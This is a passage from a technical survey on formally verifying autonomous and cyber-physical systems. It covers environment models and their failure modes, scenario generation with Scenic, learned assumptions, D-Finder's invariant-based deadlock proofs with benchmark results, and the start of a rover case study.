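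The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) observes that separating high-level decisions from the environment often leaves an implicit assumption that the environment is static and already known. This assumption is poorly suited to a robot that must map an unknown building.

### Differential equations and the cost of a grid

Physical motion is continuous, and engineers usually describe it with differential equations. For the two cars these are

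$$\dot d = v_L - v_F, \qquad \dot v_L = -w(t), \qquad \dot v_F = -u(t), \qquad 0 \le w(t) \le b_L,$$

until a car stops. The controller chooses $u$. The *disturbance* $w$ is an unknown function of time that may take any shape within its bounds. It stands for the other driver here, and in other models for wind, slopes or sensor noise. Analysis tools compute a set that contains every state the system could reach under any allowed disturbance, and then check whether that set touches a bad state.

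Many model checkers need a finite number of states, so engineers *discretise* the equations by dividing time into steps and values into cells. Both divisions lose information. If the follower approaches a stationary car at 20 m/s, the gap shrinks by 2 m in a 0.1 s step, and a model that includes only the states at the ends of the steps omits what happens in between. The engineer has to add 2 m of margin or calculate every state reachable within the step.

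The number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing a gap of up to 100 m into cells of 0.5 m, and two speeds of up to 40 m/s into cells of 0.5 m/s, gives 200 × 80 × 80 = 1.28 million combinations. Adding a car in the next lane, with its own gap and speed, multiplies this by 16,000, to about 20 billion.

Cells also add behaviour that no car has. Braking at 6 m/s² for 0.1 s reduces speed by 0.6 m/s, which always takes the car out of a speed cell 0.5 m/s wide. If the engineer halves the time step to reduce the blind interval between ticks, each step reduces speed by only 0.3 m/s, and a car near the top of a cell stays in that cell. Because the abstraction records only the cell, it then contains a run in which the car brakes forever and never slows down. A finer time step therefore needs finer speed cells too, which increases the number of states again.

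### Scenes drawn from a Scenic program

Bounds on the environment's behaviour don't distinguish rare events from common ones. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a programming language for probabilistic environment models. A *scene* is an arrangement of objects at one moment, with their positions, headings and other features. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over what the moving objects do next. In one example from the paper, a program of about 20 lines generates bumper-to-bumper traffic.

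In the syntax of that paper, the braking example could look like this:

```
model scenic.domains.driving.model

behavior BrakeAfter(delay, strength):
    do FollowLaneBehavior() for delay seconds
    while True:
        take SetThrottleAction(0), SetBrakeAction(strength)

ego = Car with speed 20          # the car under test
leader = Car ahead of ego by Range(10, 40),
    with speed 20,
    with behavior BrakeAfter(Range(2, 10), Range(0.5, 1))
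```

`Range(10, 40)` makes every distance from 10 to 40 m equally likely. The program does not fix where on the road the cars are, so Scenic picks a random point and turns the car to face along the lane. By default, it also requires objects to lie within the workspace, not overlap and be visible from the test car. A programmer can add hard requirements, which must always hold, and soft ones such as `require[0.5]`, which must hold with at least the given probability. Scenic draws random scenes until one meets all the hard requirements, whereas some newer generators use a solver to find suitable values, as *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) explains.

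At each time step, Scenic runs the behaviours of all the agents and sends their chosen actions to a simulator, which advances by one step and returns the new positions and speeds. Behaviours can react to these values, so a car can wait until the test car is within 15 m and then pull out. The same program can run in several simulators, and *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, lists CARLA and MetaDrive among those Scenic supports. The benchmark uses Scenic with ranges for quantities such as target speed and braking force.

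The result from such a model is a frequency that depends on the probabilities in the program. Suppose the follower keeps a gap of 15 m and the leader's deceleration is equally likely to take any value from 3 to 9 m/s². The follower crashes whenever the deceleration exceeds 7.06 m/s², which happens in 32% of runs. If real drivers brake that hard once in a thousand times, the same follower crashes in 0.1% of cases. Scenic can also steer its sampling towards failures, which is a good way to find bugs, but the share of failures in such a search doesn't estimate their frequency on the road.

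The simulator is also part of the environment model, and it can be wrong. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues compared a simulator with a real test track. Their Scenic program describes a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses at 1 m/s, hesitates and walks on. The program samples when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they hesitate. The team then repeated selected cases on the track with a real car and a dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, but only 62.5% of those that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe on the track.

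### What happens when the model is wrong

A model that is too permissive produces false alarms. If it lets the leader stop instantly, the required gap becomes 43.3 m, and a follower that keeps 25 m fails the check even if no car on that road can brake harder than 9 m/s².

Excess behaviour can also enter when a model sets separate bounds on quantities that share a cause. On a snowy road that limits both cars' braking to 3 m/s², a 10 m gap is still enough. If the model lets the follower's braking fall to 3 m/s² while the leader's stays at 9 m/s², the required gap is 54 m. The engineer may want to allow for this case, since the leader could be on a cleared stretch, but should do so deliberately. *A Conceptual Framework for Refining Influence Knowledge from Simulation Evidence* (2026) describes how designers leave factors such as ground friction and lighting implicit, and how simulations then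 show couplings that the listed interfaces cannot explain.

*Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) describes an industrial false alarm. The attitude controller of ESAIL, a small satellite for maritime services, should command almost no torque about one axis when the satellite already points the right way. A model checker found that the controller, taken alone, violates this requirement for some inputs. This was a false alarm because the satellite's other components restrict those inputs, and the controller's algorithm had no fault.

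If the environment model is too narrow, a proof can be valid for the model but fail to cover real conditions, as with the 6 m/s² leader. *Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni, 2026) describes a palm-sized drone that follows the walls of an apartment. Its designers assumed that its position estimate was accurate enough to keep it 200 mm from the wall. In flight, the estimate read 210 mm when the true distance was 190 mm, and the drone repeatedly hit the wall. The team observed no implementation fault. The controller kept the estimated distance at 200 mm while the real distance shrank. The repair is to include the estimation error in the model. If the error can reach 20 mm, the controller must keep an estimated distance of at least 220 mm.

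Ferrando, Dennis and Fisher (2018) suggest using the environment model for the proof and then in a run-time monitor that compares it with the real surroundings, to catch a model that is too narrow.

Contradictory assumptions are worse still, because they let a proof succeed for any system. Suppose one team records that the leader never brakes harder than 6 m/s². Another team, working from a test specification, records that the leader goes from 20 m/s to a standstill within 3 s, which takes at least 6.7 m/s². Each assumption is reasonable alone, but no leader satisfies both. The guarantee "if the assumptions hold, there is no crash" is then *vacuous*, meaning that it is true for any follower, even one without brakes. The danger grows with the number of contracts, since different people write them and a compositional proof joins them all with "and".

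Component models can have a similar problem. If the leader's component reaches a state with no enabled tick, time stops for the whole BIP model, so a crash that would have happened a second later is unreachable and the safety proof succeeds. A deadlock check finds this error, and a satisfiability check finds the contradictory pair by searching for an environment that meets every assumption. Li and colleagues' definition requires that an assumption be possible both to satisfy and to violate. The tool in *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) reports vacuous satisfaction separately from ordinary satisfaction. For example, one requirement describes how a network monitor must respond to attacks, and a model in which no attack ever happened would satisfy it trivially. Contradictory requirements are at least noticeable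 in Scenic, because the sampler never finds a scene that meets them.

### Deriving assumptions from the system

One way to find a contract's assumptions is to start from the component and work out in which environments it behaves correctly. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry proposed this in 2016, and *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) formulates it as a formal problem. The engineer may not know some parameter values, how the surrounding objects behave, or even which objects are there. Data can supply the missing parameters, but unknown behaviour and unknown objects are much harder to handle, and the 2019 paper focuses on these.

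In Seshia's example, an automated car drives at 20 m/s past a slow queue in the next lane, and any car in the queue might pull out. He derives the assumption that the nearest car moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next one at less than 0.5 m/s. Cars beyond the 40 m braking distance are not restricted. The automated car rechecks the assumption every few milliseconds. Seshia calls the reasoning tedious even for so small a case, and it is also easy to get wrong. He allows 2 s for the stop, but constant braking from 20 m/s over 40 m takes 4 s, so the thresholds are best treated as illustrative.

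Seshia wants an algorithm to find the weakest sufficient assumption, with two practical conditions: the car must be able to check it cheaply while driving, and a violation must show up early enough for the car to react. His method treats control as a game between system and environment on a finite grid:

1. Check whether some controller can meet the requirement against every environment. If so, no assumption is needed.
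2. If not, build a graph of all the ways in which the environment can force a failure.
3. Find a cheapest set of edges that separates the starting states from the failures, at least $T$ steps before any failure.
4. Turn each of those edges into a rule of the form "if the situation is $a$ now, $b$ does not come next".

He tries this on a car that must keep another car in sight while a third can cut in and block its view. With $T = 1$, the algorithm returns three forbidden moves for the other cars. The explicit graph does not scale to large problems, the sensor model is very simple, and the method only suits problems where planning on a grid makes sense.

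In *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020) learn assumptions from simulated runs. They feed random input signals into a component model and label each signal good or bad according to whether the output meets its requirement. Their algorithm tries formula templates from shortest to longest and uses a decision tree to fit the numerical parameters in each. Once a formula separates good inputs from bad ones accurately enough, they use a search tool to look for an input that satisfies the formula but still produces a bad output. They add any such input to the bad examples and repeat the process.

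For a model of an automatic transmission, the algorithm took 28 seconds to find that engine and vehicle speed stay within limits if the throttle stays below about 40.4 during a certain part of the run. The formula classified 98% of 300 test signals correctly. The researchers could check the algorithm better on an oscillator they built themselves, because they knew the correct answer. The oscillator's output becomes too large if a second input turns negative within 3 s of the first. The learned assumption forbids this for 5 s, probably because the training signals included no case between 3 and 5 s. This error is safe, but it rules out environments in which the component works. Finding no counterexample also does not prove that none exists.

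Gaaloul and colleagues' tool, EPIcuRus, generates candidate assumptions by genetic programming, which repeatedly mutates and recombines formulas and keeps the better ones. It then uses a model checker to try to prove them sound. It found provably sound assumptions for 31 of 32 combinations of requirement and input type, compared with 26 for decision trees and 22 for random search.

For hard components, an engineer may have to choose between an assumption that describes most of the acceptable environments and one with a proof. For the satellite controller, the assumption that the engineers wrote by hand keeps a ten-term expression, built from rotation speeds and the wheels' momentum, between −1 and 1. EPIcuRus could learn formulas close to it, but model checkers tend to return no result on assumptions that complex. When the team required a proof, EPIcuRus took about six hours and produced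 a simpler, more restrictive assumption.

In later work, Ayoughi and colleagues learn more of the model itself, deriving whole state machines from recorded runs and using decision trees to divide numeric inputs into intervals. On average, these machines had 49% fewer states and transitions than machines built on experts' intervals, and were more accurate. For an aircraft autopilot, the machines showed the input conditions under which it reaches its target altitude.

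### What published guarantees assume

Li and colleagues examined how researchers state their assumptions. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance published between 2014 and 2024. They sorted these by hand using *grounded theory*, a method that derives categories from the material instead of setting them in advance. They also tried to write each assumption as a formula and noted which elements of language it needed. An assumption could receive several tags, so the shares below are of all 637 tags.

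| Kind of assumption | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | the chosen abstraction, how faithful the model is, properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | surroundings and other agents, people, faults, simulators and other fixed tools |
| Physical | 18.7% | dynamics, limits of actuators, starting states, timing |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | sensors, learned perception |

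Safety is the most common guarantee, at 27% of guarantee tags. Many safety results hold only from certain starting states. Safety guarantees come with assumptions about perception less often than one would expect, given how many accidents begin with a missed obstacle. Assumptions specific to neural networks are rare, even for systems that contain a neural network. Surroundings and other agents account for 7.1% of the tags, and human behaviour for less than 6%. Probability and statistics make up only 14% of the language elements, because many papers replace randomness with fixed worst-case bounds.

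According to the study, researchers should state whether a guarantee depends on the starting state and what they need from sensors and perception, give figures for their neural networks (such as a limit on how fast the output can change with the input), and report risk levels explicitly. A short test of how the result changes when an assumption weakens would also help, such as the step from 6 to 9 m/s² in the braking example.

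The percentages describe how researchers write about systems, and only loosely how the systems work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the "abstraction" category is broad enough to include assumptions about sensors, and page limits may explain some omissions. The selection also favours papers with explicit guarantees. Papers with vague guarantees are unlikely to be more careful about assumptions, so the field as a whole may well be less careful than the percentages suggest.

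### Other agents, including those that adapt

In many environments, people are the hardest part to model. The pedestrian on the test track hesitates on a schedule drawn before the run starts, so it doesn't react to the car, even by stepping back when the car fails to slow down. Reactive models need data on how people respond. Seshia and colleagues mention models of human drivers built from experiments in driving simulators. Chen et al. (2019), in *Counter-Example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, learn a conservative bound that contains the other agents' possible reactions with high probability. If verification fails under this bound, the algorithm uses the counterexamples to refine it. They applied this method to a toy system of several robots and to a lane change, using recordings of real drivers.

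Using a model fitted to recordings means assuming that other agents will keep behaving as they did, which is doubtful when they can learn. Suppose automated cars keep the 21 m gap required for a leader that can brake at 9 m/s². Other drivers learn that they can easily cut into the gap and that the automated car always gives way. As more of them do so, the automated car often ends up 8 m behind a new leader, a starting state that its proof does not cover. The recordings were accurate when they were made, but the controller has since changed how other drivers behave. Another company's learned driving system could pick up this behaviour much faster than human drivers, and a software update could spread it to a whole fleet overnight.

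Bounds cope with adaptation better than distributions do. A proof that covers every lead car braking at up to 9 m/s² covers the most hostile one, even if it learned to be hostile, and no car can learn to brake harder than its tyres allow. But physical limits alone are rarely enough. A car in the next lane can physically swerve in 1 m ahead and brake, and no following distance protects against that. A useful proof therefore has to assume some restraint by the other agent, which an adaptive agent may abandon. If the other agent is a machine, its maker can guarantee that restraint in a contract, but only for the version the maker has verified.

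## Proofs built from component and interaction invariants

Verification with contracts requires finding assumptions, which can be hard, for example when they concern the environment. Verimag's D-Finder, first presented in 2009, avoids this search. It uses only guarantees that hold whatever a component's partners do, and computes the other facts required for the proof from the interactions between components.

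### The proof rule

Bensalem and colleagues give the rule behind the tool:

$$\frac{B_i\langle\Phi_i\rangle \ \text{ for every } i \qquad \Psi \in II \qquad \left(\bigwedge_i \Phi_i\right)\wedge\Psi \;\Rightarrow\; \Phi}{\gamma(B_1,\dots,B_n)\,\langle\Phi\rangle}$$

Each $\Phi_i$ is a *component invariant*, a statement true in every state that component $B_i$ can reach by itself. $\Psi$ is an *interaction invariant*, a statement about which states of different components can occur together, and $II$ is the set of such statements that hold for this system. If the component invariants and $\Psi$ together imply the property $\Phi$, the whole system satisfies $\Phi$. The component invariants still hold after composition because interactions without data can only restrict what a component does.

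D-Finder mainly checks for deadlock. The set of deadlocked states, DIS, contains the states in which every interaction is disabled:

$$DIS = \bigwedge_{a\in\gamma}\neg\, en(a),$$

where $en(a)$ means that interaction $a$ is enabled. The property to prove is then $\neg DIS$. A programmer can write DIS down directly from the guards, without exploring any states. The hard part is to show that the system never enters it.

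### Component invariants by forward propagation

To obtain a component invariant, D-Finder starts from a statement that allows every state and repeatedly tightens it:

$$\Phi^0 = \text{true}, \qquad \Phi^{k+1} = Init \vee post(\Phi^k).$$

Here $Init$ describes the starting states, and $post(\Phi)$ describes the states the component can enter in one step from a state satisfying $\Phi$. Every statement in this sequence is an inductive invariant at least as strong as the one before, so the tool can stop after any round and still have a sound result. It usually continues until the component cannot deadlock by itself in any state the invariant allows. Any remaining deadlock must then come from how components synchronise.

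For the reactor's Controller, the first round gives $\theta \le 1000$ while heating and $\theta \ge 99$ while cooling. The upper limit comes from the guard on heating, and the lower limit from a 2-degree step down from 101. A second round changes nothing. The result is true but loose, since it allows the Controller to be heating at −40 degrees. The iteration cannot exclude that state because the state has a possible predecessor at −41 degrees, which has one at −42, and so on.

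Bensalem and colleagues use a tighter invariant for the Controller, $100 \le \theta \le 1000$ in both locations, and refer to further techniques for generating such invariants. This invariant is not inductive, because a cooling step from 101 degrees would lead to 99. It becomes inductive with the added condition that the temperature is even during cooling. Cooling starts at 1000 and lowers the temperature by 2 degrees per step, so the Controller never cools from 101. Each rod's invariant allows the rod to be out with $t_i \ge 0$ or in with $t_i \ge 3600$.

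Computing $post$ exactly can be slow, because the solver has to eliminate the variables that describe the previous state. D-Finder can use a faster approximation, which discards any part of a statement mentioning a variable that the transition changes. For example, a rod's timer does not change when the rod moves in, so the approximation can carry the guard $t_i \ge 3600$ over to the new location.

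### Traps and why they stay marked

Component invariants do not specify which locations different components can occupy at the same time. D-Finder derives this information from a *Petri net*, a graph in which tokens move between places. Each location of each component is a place, and each component has one token, which marks its current location. Each interaction is a transition that moves the tokens of all participating components at once.

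A *trap* is a set of places with the following property: every interaction that takes a token out of the set also puts a token into it. If $L^\bullet$ denotes the interactions that take a token from $L$, and ${}^\bullet L$ those that put one in, the condition is

$$L^\bullet \subseteq {}^\bullet L.$$

A trap is *marked* if it contains at least one token. Once marked, it stays marked because, by the definition of a trap, any interaction that moves a token out also places a participant's token in the trap. Each trap that is marked at the start therefore gives an invariant of the form "at least one of these locations is occupied", and the interaction invariant is the conjunction of these statements.

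Bozga, Iosif and Sifakis (2018) give a small example in *Checking Deadlock-Freedom of Parametric Component-Based Systems*. A semaphore (a lock on a shared resource) is free or taken, and two tasks are each waiting or busy. A task becomes busy in the same step as the semaphore becomes taken, and goes back to waiting in the same step as the semaphore becomes free. The set {free, busy1, busy2} is a trap because taking the semaphore removes a token from "free" but adds one to "busy1" or "busy2", and releasing it does the reverse. The set {taken, waiting1, waiting2} is also a trap.

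These two traps are enough to rule out deadlock without listing the states of the combined system. When the semaphore is free, the system can be stuck only if no task is waiting, but the trap {taken, waiting1, waiting2} guarantees a waiting task because "taken" is empty. When the semaphore is taken, the system can be stuck only if no task is busy, but the other trap guarantees a busy one.

A computer can find traps by solving a logical formula. It uses one true-or-false variable per location, which is true if the location belongs to the set. Each interaction gives a constraint. For task 1 taking the semaphore, the constraint is

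$$(\text{free} \vee \text{waiting}_1) \Rightarrow (\text{taken} \vee \text{busy}_1).$$

Every solution of the constraints is a trap. D-Finder can use a solver to find the minimal traps one at a time, or compute them all at once with binary decision diagrams, a compact way to store large formulas. Either method can fail on a large system, because computing the minimal traps is NP-complete and the diagrams can grow unpredictably. Missing some traps only weakens $\Psi$, so it does not make a proof wrong.

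For components with variables, D-Finder looks for traps in their finite abstractions. The reactor's abstraction groups the rods' timer values and separates the start of the Controller's heating phase ($\theta = 100$) from the rest of that phase. The abstraction keeps every transition of the original system, so its trap invariants also hold for the original.

### True or inconclusive

In the last step, D-Finder passes the formula

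$$\left(\bigwedge_i \Phi_i\right) \wedge \Psi \wedge \neg\Phi$$

to Yices, a solver that searches for values that make a formula true. If there are none, the property holds and the answer is "true". If Yices finds some, the answer is "inconclusive". The solution describes a state in which the property fails, but the invariants are over-approximations and the system may never reach that state.

The user can then ask for stronger component invariants. These produce finer abstractions and therefore stronger interaction invariants, so each round can eliminate more candidates. The user can also pass the candidates to BIP's state-exploration tool or give up. The rule never proves that a deadlock is real.

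### Two rods are not enough

For the reactor model with two rods, the component invariants rule out all but five families of possible deadlock. In the table, a "resting" rod is out and has a timer below 3600 s.

| Controller | Rod1 | Rod2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooling, 100 degrees | out | out | a trap excludes it |
| heating, 1000 degrees | in | in | a trap excludes it |
| heating, 1000 degrees | in | resting | false alarm |
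| heating, 1000 degrees | resting | in | false alarm |
| heating, 1000 degrees | resting | resting | real |

The trap that excludes cooling with both rods out consists of the two "in" locations and "heating". Whenever the Controller leaves "heating", a rod moves in, and whenever a rod moves out, the Controller returns to "heating". A similar trap of the two "out" locations and "cooling" excludes heating with both rods in, and three families remain.

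To eliminate the two false alarms, Bensalem and colleagues drop the variables and explore the remaining system. It has eight combinations of locations but reaches only three: heating with both rods out, cooling with only the first rod in, and cooling with only the second rod in. So a rod is never in while the Controller is heating.

Traps miss this fact because the trap condition has to hold for every interaction, even from states the system never reaches, such as having both rods in during cooling. From that state, one rod could move out and leave the other in as heating began. An invariant that counts tokens would work, stating that the number of rods in is 1 during cooling and 0 during heating. Verimag lists an option for computing such linear invariants, which may be stronger than traps but are inefficient for large systems.

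Arithmetic confirms the real deadlock. Heating from 100 to 1000 degrees takes 900 s and cooling takes 450 s. Both timers start at 3600.

| Time (s) | Event | Rod1 timer | Rod2 timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1000 degrees, Rod1 moves in | – | 4500 |
| 1350 | 100 degrees, Rod1 moves out | 0 | 4950 |
| 2250 | 1000 degrees, Rod2 moves in | 900 | – |
| 2700 | 100 degrees, Rod2 moves out | 1350 | 0 |
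| 3600 | 1000 degrees, no rod ready | 2250 | 900 |

If the Controller uses Rod1 first, Rod1 has rested for only 900 s when a rod is next needed, so the Controller must use Rod2. Using Rod2 first gives the same sequence with the rods swapped. Every run of this model therefore ends in a complete shutdown exactly one hour after the start.

Three rods are enough, but with no margin. Each full cycle takes 1350 s, so the rod that moved out at 1350 s is next needed at 4950 s, when it has rested for exactly the required 3600 s. If the required rest were 3601 s, the reactor would shut down. With four rods, at least two are always ready when cooling has to start.

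D-Finder nevertheless leaves 15 candidate deadlocks for the four-rod reactor, all of them false alarms. The published counts fit the formula $2^n - 1$ for $n$ rods, because each rod may be in or resting and a trap excludes only the case with all of them in. Four rods work because they were last used at different times, but the invariants cannot express this because they do not relate one rod's timer to another's.

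### Benchmarks

Bensalem and colleagues published these results in March 2010:

| System | Components | Time | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, 2 rods | 3 | 3 s | 3 |
| Reactor, 4 rods | 5 | 6 s | 15 |
| Utopar, 40 cars and 256 calling units | 297 | 3 min 46 s | 0 |
| Utopar, 60 cars and 625 calling units | 686 | 25 min 29 s | 0 |
| Readers and writer, 10,000 readers | 10,002 | 36 min 10 s | 0 |
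| Dining philosophers, 3,001 philosophers | 6,001 | 54 min 34 s | 1 |

The computer had a 3.0 GHz Pentium 4 processor and 1 GB of memory, which was modest even then. Bensalem, Bozga and colleagues report using the same hardware for all the runs in *D-Finder*, their paper describing the tool.

Utopar is an automated transport system from a European research project, in which driverless cars respond to calls under a central control system. It is the most realistic of these examples, but the researchers simplified it heavily by removing the data that components exchange and the continuous motion of the cars. They proved that the system of cars, calling units and central control never deadlocks. The proof does not cover collisions, because the model does not include the cars' positions.

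In the dining philosophers problem, philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each takes the left fork, then the right one, eats, and puts both back. If all of them take their left fork, nobody can continue. This is the only candidate deadlock listed in the table. On this problem, the model checker Spin ran out of memory at 17 philosophers, and NuSMV, the predecessor of nuXmv, ran out at 150.

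An incremental version of the method is much faster. In *Incremental Component-based Construction and Deadlock Checking*, Bensalem, Nguyen and colleagues (2009) divide the interactions into groups, such as those of the first half of the table and those of the second. The trap constraints for the whole system are the constraints of all groups joined with "and", so the tool can simplify each group separately, eliminating the locations that occur in no other group, and then combine the much smaller results. The resulting invariant is the same as without the division. With an even number of philosophers, the method therefore still reports two false alarms beside the real deadlock.

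Verimag's undated results page lists a time of 4 min 57 s for 3,000 philosophers with the incremental method. Spin exceeded the one-hour limit at 100 philosophers, and NuSMV at 500. The page does not list the computer used, so the 4 min 57 s is not directly comparable with the 54 minutes from 2010. A fairer comparison is with D-Finder's original method on the same page, which took 19 min 30 s for 1,500 philosophers, while the incremental method took 1 min 34 s.

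Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the model checkers is not completely balanced, because D-Finder uses heuristics and is tuned for deadlock. NuSMV and Spin check a far wider range of properties, and any counterexample they find is a real run of the model. D-Finder can finish without an answer, as it does for the four-rod reactor. The benchmarks with thousands of components are highly regular. Most consist of many copies of a tiny component that interacts with few others, which probably suits a method that works from local constraints.

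### What the restrictions exclude

The published method leaves out priorities and data transfer. Leaving out data transfer is the more serious restriction for a cyber-physical system, because its sensors have to pass on measurements.

The rule can prove any property of states, but the tool's heuristics for component invariants are designed for deadlock. Bensalem and colleagues leave an extension to other properties for future work. Freedom from deadlock is a useful but weak property, because a car that never deadlocks may still crash.

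### Adding clocks

The four-rod false alarms come from missing information about time. *Compositional Verification for Timed Systems Based on Automatic Invariant Generation* (Ben Rayana, Aștefănoaei and colleagues, 2015) adds this information with *history clocks*. The method gives each component an extra clock per action to measure the time since that action last happened. No guard tests these clocks, so they do not change the system's behaviour.

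When an interaction happens, all its participants reset the matching clocks at the same moment, and from then on the clocks agree until one of the actions happens again. If an action $a$ can take part in several interactions, its clock shows the time since the most recent of them:

$$h_a = \min_{\alpha \ni a} h_\alpha.$$

When two interactions $\alpha$ and $\beta$ need the same action $a$ of one component, they also cannot follow each other too closely:

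$$|h_\alpha - h_\beta| \ge k_a,$$

where $k_a$ is the shortest time that component needs between two executions of $a$. The tool can compute $k_a$ from the component alone. At the end, it eliminates the history clocks from the combined formula, which leaves relations between the original clocks.

These *separation constraints* explain why three rods are enough. The Controller starts heating at most once every 1350 s, and each start sends one rod out to rest. When the temperature reaches 1000 degrees, the latest start was 900 s earlier. If all three rods have been used and are out, they have rested for at least 900, 2250 and 3600 s, so one is ready.

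Ben Rayana and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called RTD-Finder and tested it on a reactor with slightly different numbers. On a 3.2 GHz four-core Intel computer with 15.6 GiB of memory, it proved that a version with 300 rods is free of deadlock in 5 min 47 s. Uppaal, a leading model checker for timed systems, had produced no result for 10 rods after five hours and 436,519 states. RTD-Finder succeeded partly because the rods are identical, which lets it assume one order in which they were last used instead of considering all $n!$ orders. Uppaal did better on smaller systems in general and on a railway-crossing example.

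RTD-Finder also proved properties other than deadlock-freedom. It took about 15 s to show that a model pacemaker never paces the ventricle within a set interval after sensing a heartbeat there. But the method is incomplete, and in 2015 the tool could not determine whether a counterexample was real. It also did not support data variables, so it could handle the rods' clocks but not a sensor's distance estimate.

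### Proofs for any number of components

A proof for 686 components does not cover 687. An operator who adds one car to Utopar would have to run the tool again. Bozga and colleagues' 2018 method instead proves freedom from deadlock for every number of components at once. The engineer describes the interactions with a logical formula that contains "there is" and "for all". For the semaphore with $n$ tasks, the computed invariant is

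$$(\text{free} \vee \text{taken}) \wedge \forall i\,(w_i \vee u_i) \wedge (\text{free} \vee \exists i\, u_i) \wedge (\text{taken} \vee \exists i\, w_i),$$

where $w_i$ means that task $i$ is waiting and $u_i$ that it is busy. The last two parts are the traps from the two-task example, now in a form that does not depend on $n$. The argument against deadlock is the same as before.

On eight textbook examples, generating the formulas took between 5 and 409 milliseconds and solving them took at most 50 milliseconds, on a 2 GHz virtual machine with 4 GB of memory. The method proved six of the eight free of deadlock. The other two can deadlock, but only for certain numbers of components. In one, workers start in pairs and can only finish all together, so an odd number leaves one worker without a partner while the others wait for it.

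The logic of this first version treats all components of a type alike and cannot refer to a component's neighbours. *Structural Invariants for Parametric Verification of Systems with Almost Linear Architectures* (Bozga, Iosif and Sifakis, 2019) adds a way to do this, which covers rings and pipelines. For the version of the dining philosophers problem in which each philosopher picks up both forks in one step, the method proves freedom from deadlock for any number of philosophers in about 0.1 s.

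It fails at first on a well-known variant in which philosophers pick up one fork at a time and one of them starts with the opposite hand. This system is free of deadlock, but the traps allow a stuck state in which one philosopher is eating while one of the forks that philosopher needs is free. To exclude this state, the researchers take a small window of neighbouring components, let the parts of any interaction inside the window happen without the parts outside, and compute every state the window can reach. The result holds for every such window around the table and includes the missing fact that a fork next to an eating philosopher is not free. Since no algorithm can decide safety for all systems of this kind, the method will still fail on some of them whatever invariants researchers add.

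### Comparison with assume-guarantee reasoning

Researchers have tried to automate the two hard steps of assume-guarantee reasoning, finding the assumptions and dividing the system. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke evaluated such tools in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2008). According to Bensalem and colleagues, the tools outperformed ordinary model checkers on only 30% of a set of finite-state benchmarks. Later work did significantly better by dividing systems into more than two parts.

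D-Finder outperformed the model checkers on every case where Bensalem and colleagues tried both, but they chose the cases themselves and checked only for deadlock. The 30% figure comes from a broader evaluation by outside researchers, so the two results measure different things.

The lack of assumptions also makes many useful guarantees harder to express, because a component invariant must hold in all circumstances. For example, the braking car's laser is accurate only when there is no rain or snow. A contract can state that condition directly, but for D-Finder an engineer would have to model the weather as another component and make the laser synchronise with it. Contracts therefore seem better suited to guarantees about measurements, and D-Finder to questions about coordination, such as whether a group of machines can block each other.

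### What the method could prove about a neural component

The rule allows components that are neural networks, although none of the benchmarks above contains one. A component invariant can be any over-approximation of the component's behavior, so the proof needs only a true statement about the network's behavior, not the network's parameters. Another tool can supply that statement.

If a network again controls the reactor under a contract to start cooling between 900 and 1000 degrees, three rods are no longer enough. If the network starts cooling at 900 degrees every time, heating takes 800 s and cooling 400 s, so the three rods move in at 800, 2000 and 3200 s. At 4500 s the temperature is back at 1000 degrees, and the first rod, which moved out at 1200 s, has rested for only 3300 s. The reactor shuts down even though the network meets its contract. With a fourth rod, one is always ready,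 with roughly 800 s to spare. The separation constraints of Ben Rayana and colleagues express this argument, with about 1200 s between uses instead of 1350 s.

Replacing the network with a looser model, one that can do more, is sound for ordinary safety properties but can hide deadlocks. A deadlock is a state in which no step is possible, and the looser model may allow a step there that the real network never takes. For example, at 950 degrees the contract allows the Controller either to start cooling or to wait. A real controller might allow only cooling, which cannot start until a rod is ready, so the real system could be stuck in a state where the model can still wait. The engineer therefore needs an upper limit on what the network may do, to calculate which states are reachable, and a lower limit on what it will always permit, to calculate DIS.

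The method could prove much less about perception, because a contract on the accuracy of a distance estimate needs data transfer, which the published method excludes. An engineer could reduce the camera to a few discrete outputs, such as "obstacle" and "clear", and prove that the braking logic and the actuator never block each other whichever output arrives. The invariants could not establish that "clear" is always correct, so any proof that relies on this would have to assume it.

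## Case studies on a robot, a satellite and industrial systems

Most of D-Finder's benchmarks are regular models that researchers wrote to measure the tool. Case studies apply such methods to software for realistic machines, whose components are irregular and whose designers have priorities other than ease of proof. They can show that a method works at that scale, and some uncover real faults. The tools' developers took part in every study below, and no second team looked for the same faults by ordinary testing, so the studies give little evidence of how many faults the tools miss or how much work they save.

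### The Dala rover in BIP

Dala is a wheeled outdoor robot at the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse. Researchers from LAAS and Verimag used it to rehearse a Mars mission, in which the rover drives to chosen locations, photographs the ground, watches for red rocks on the way and sends its pictures to a simulated orbiter. An upper level of software decides what to do next, and a *functional level*, the subject of the study, carries it out. According to Verimag, the rover's embedded code has more than 500,000 lines of C.

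LAAS builds the functional level with GenoM, a tool that generates software modules from description files and a common template. For example, the module Aspect builds a map of obstacles, NDD steers around them and RFLEX controls the wheels. Each module offers *services*, such as NDD's GoTo, which the upper level requests by message. Each module also publishes its results in *posters*, which other modules read.

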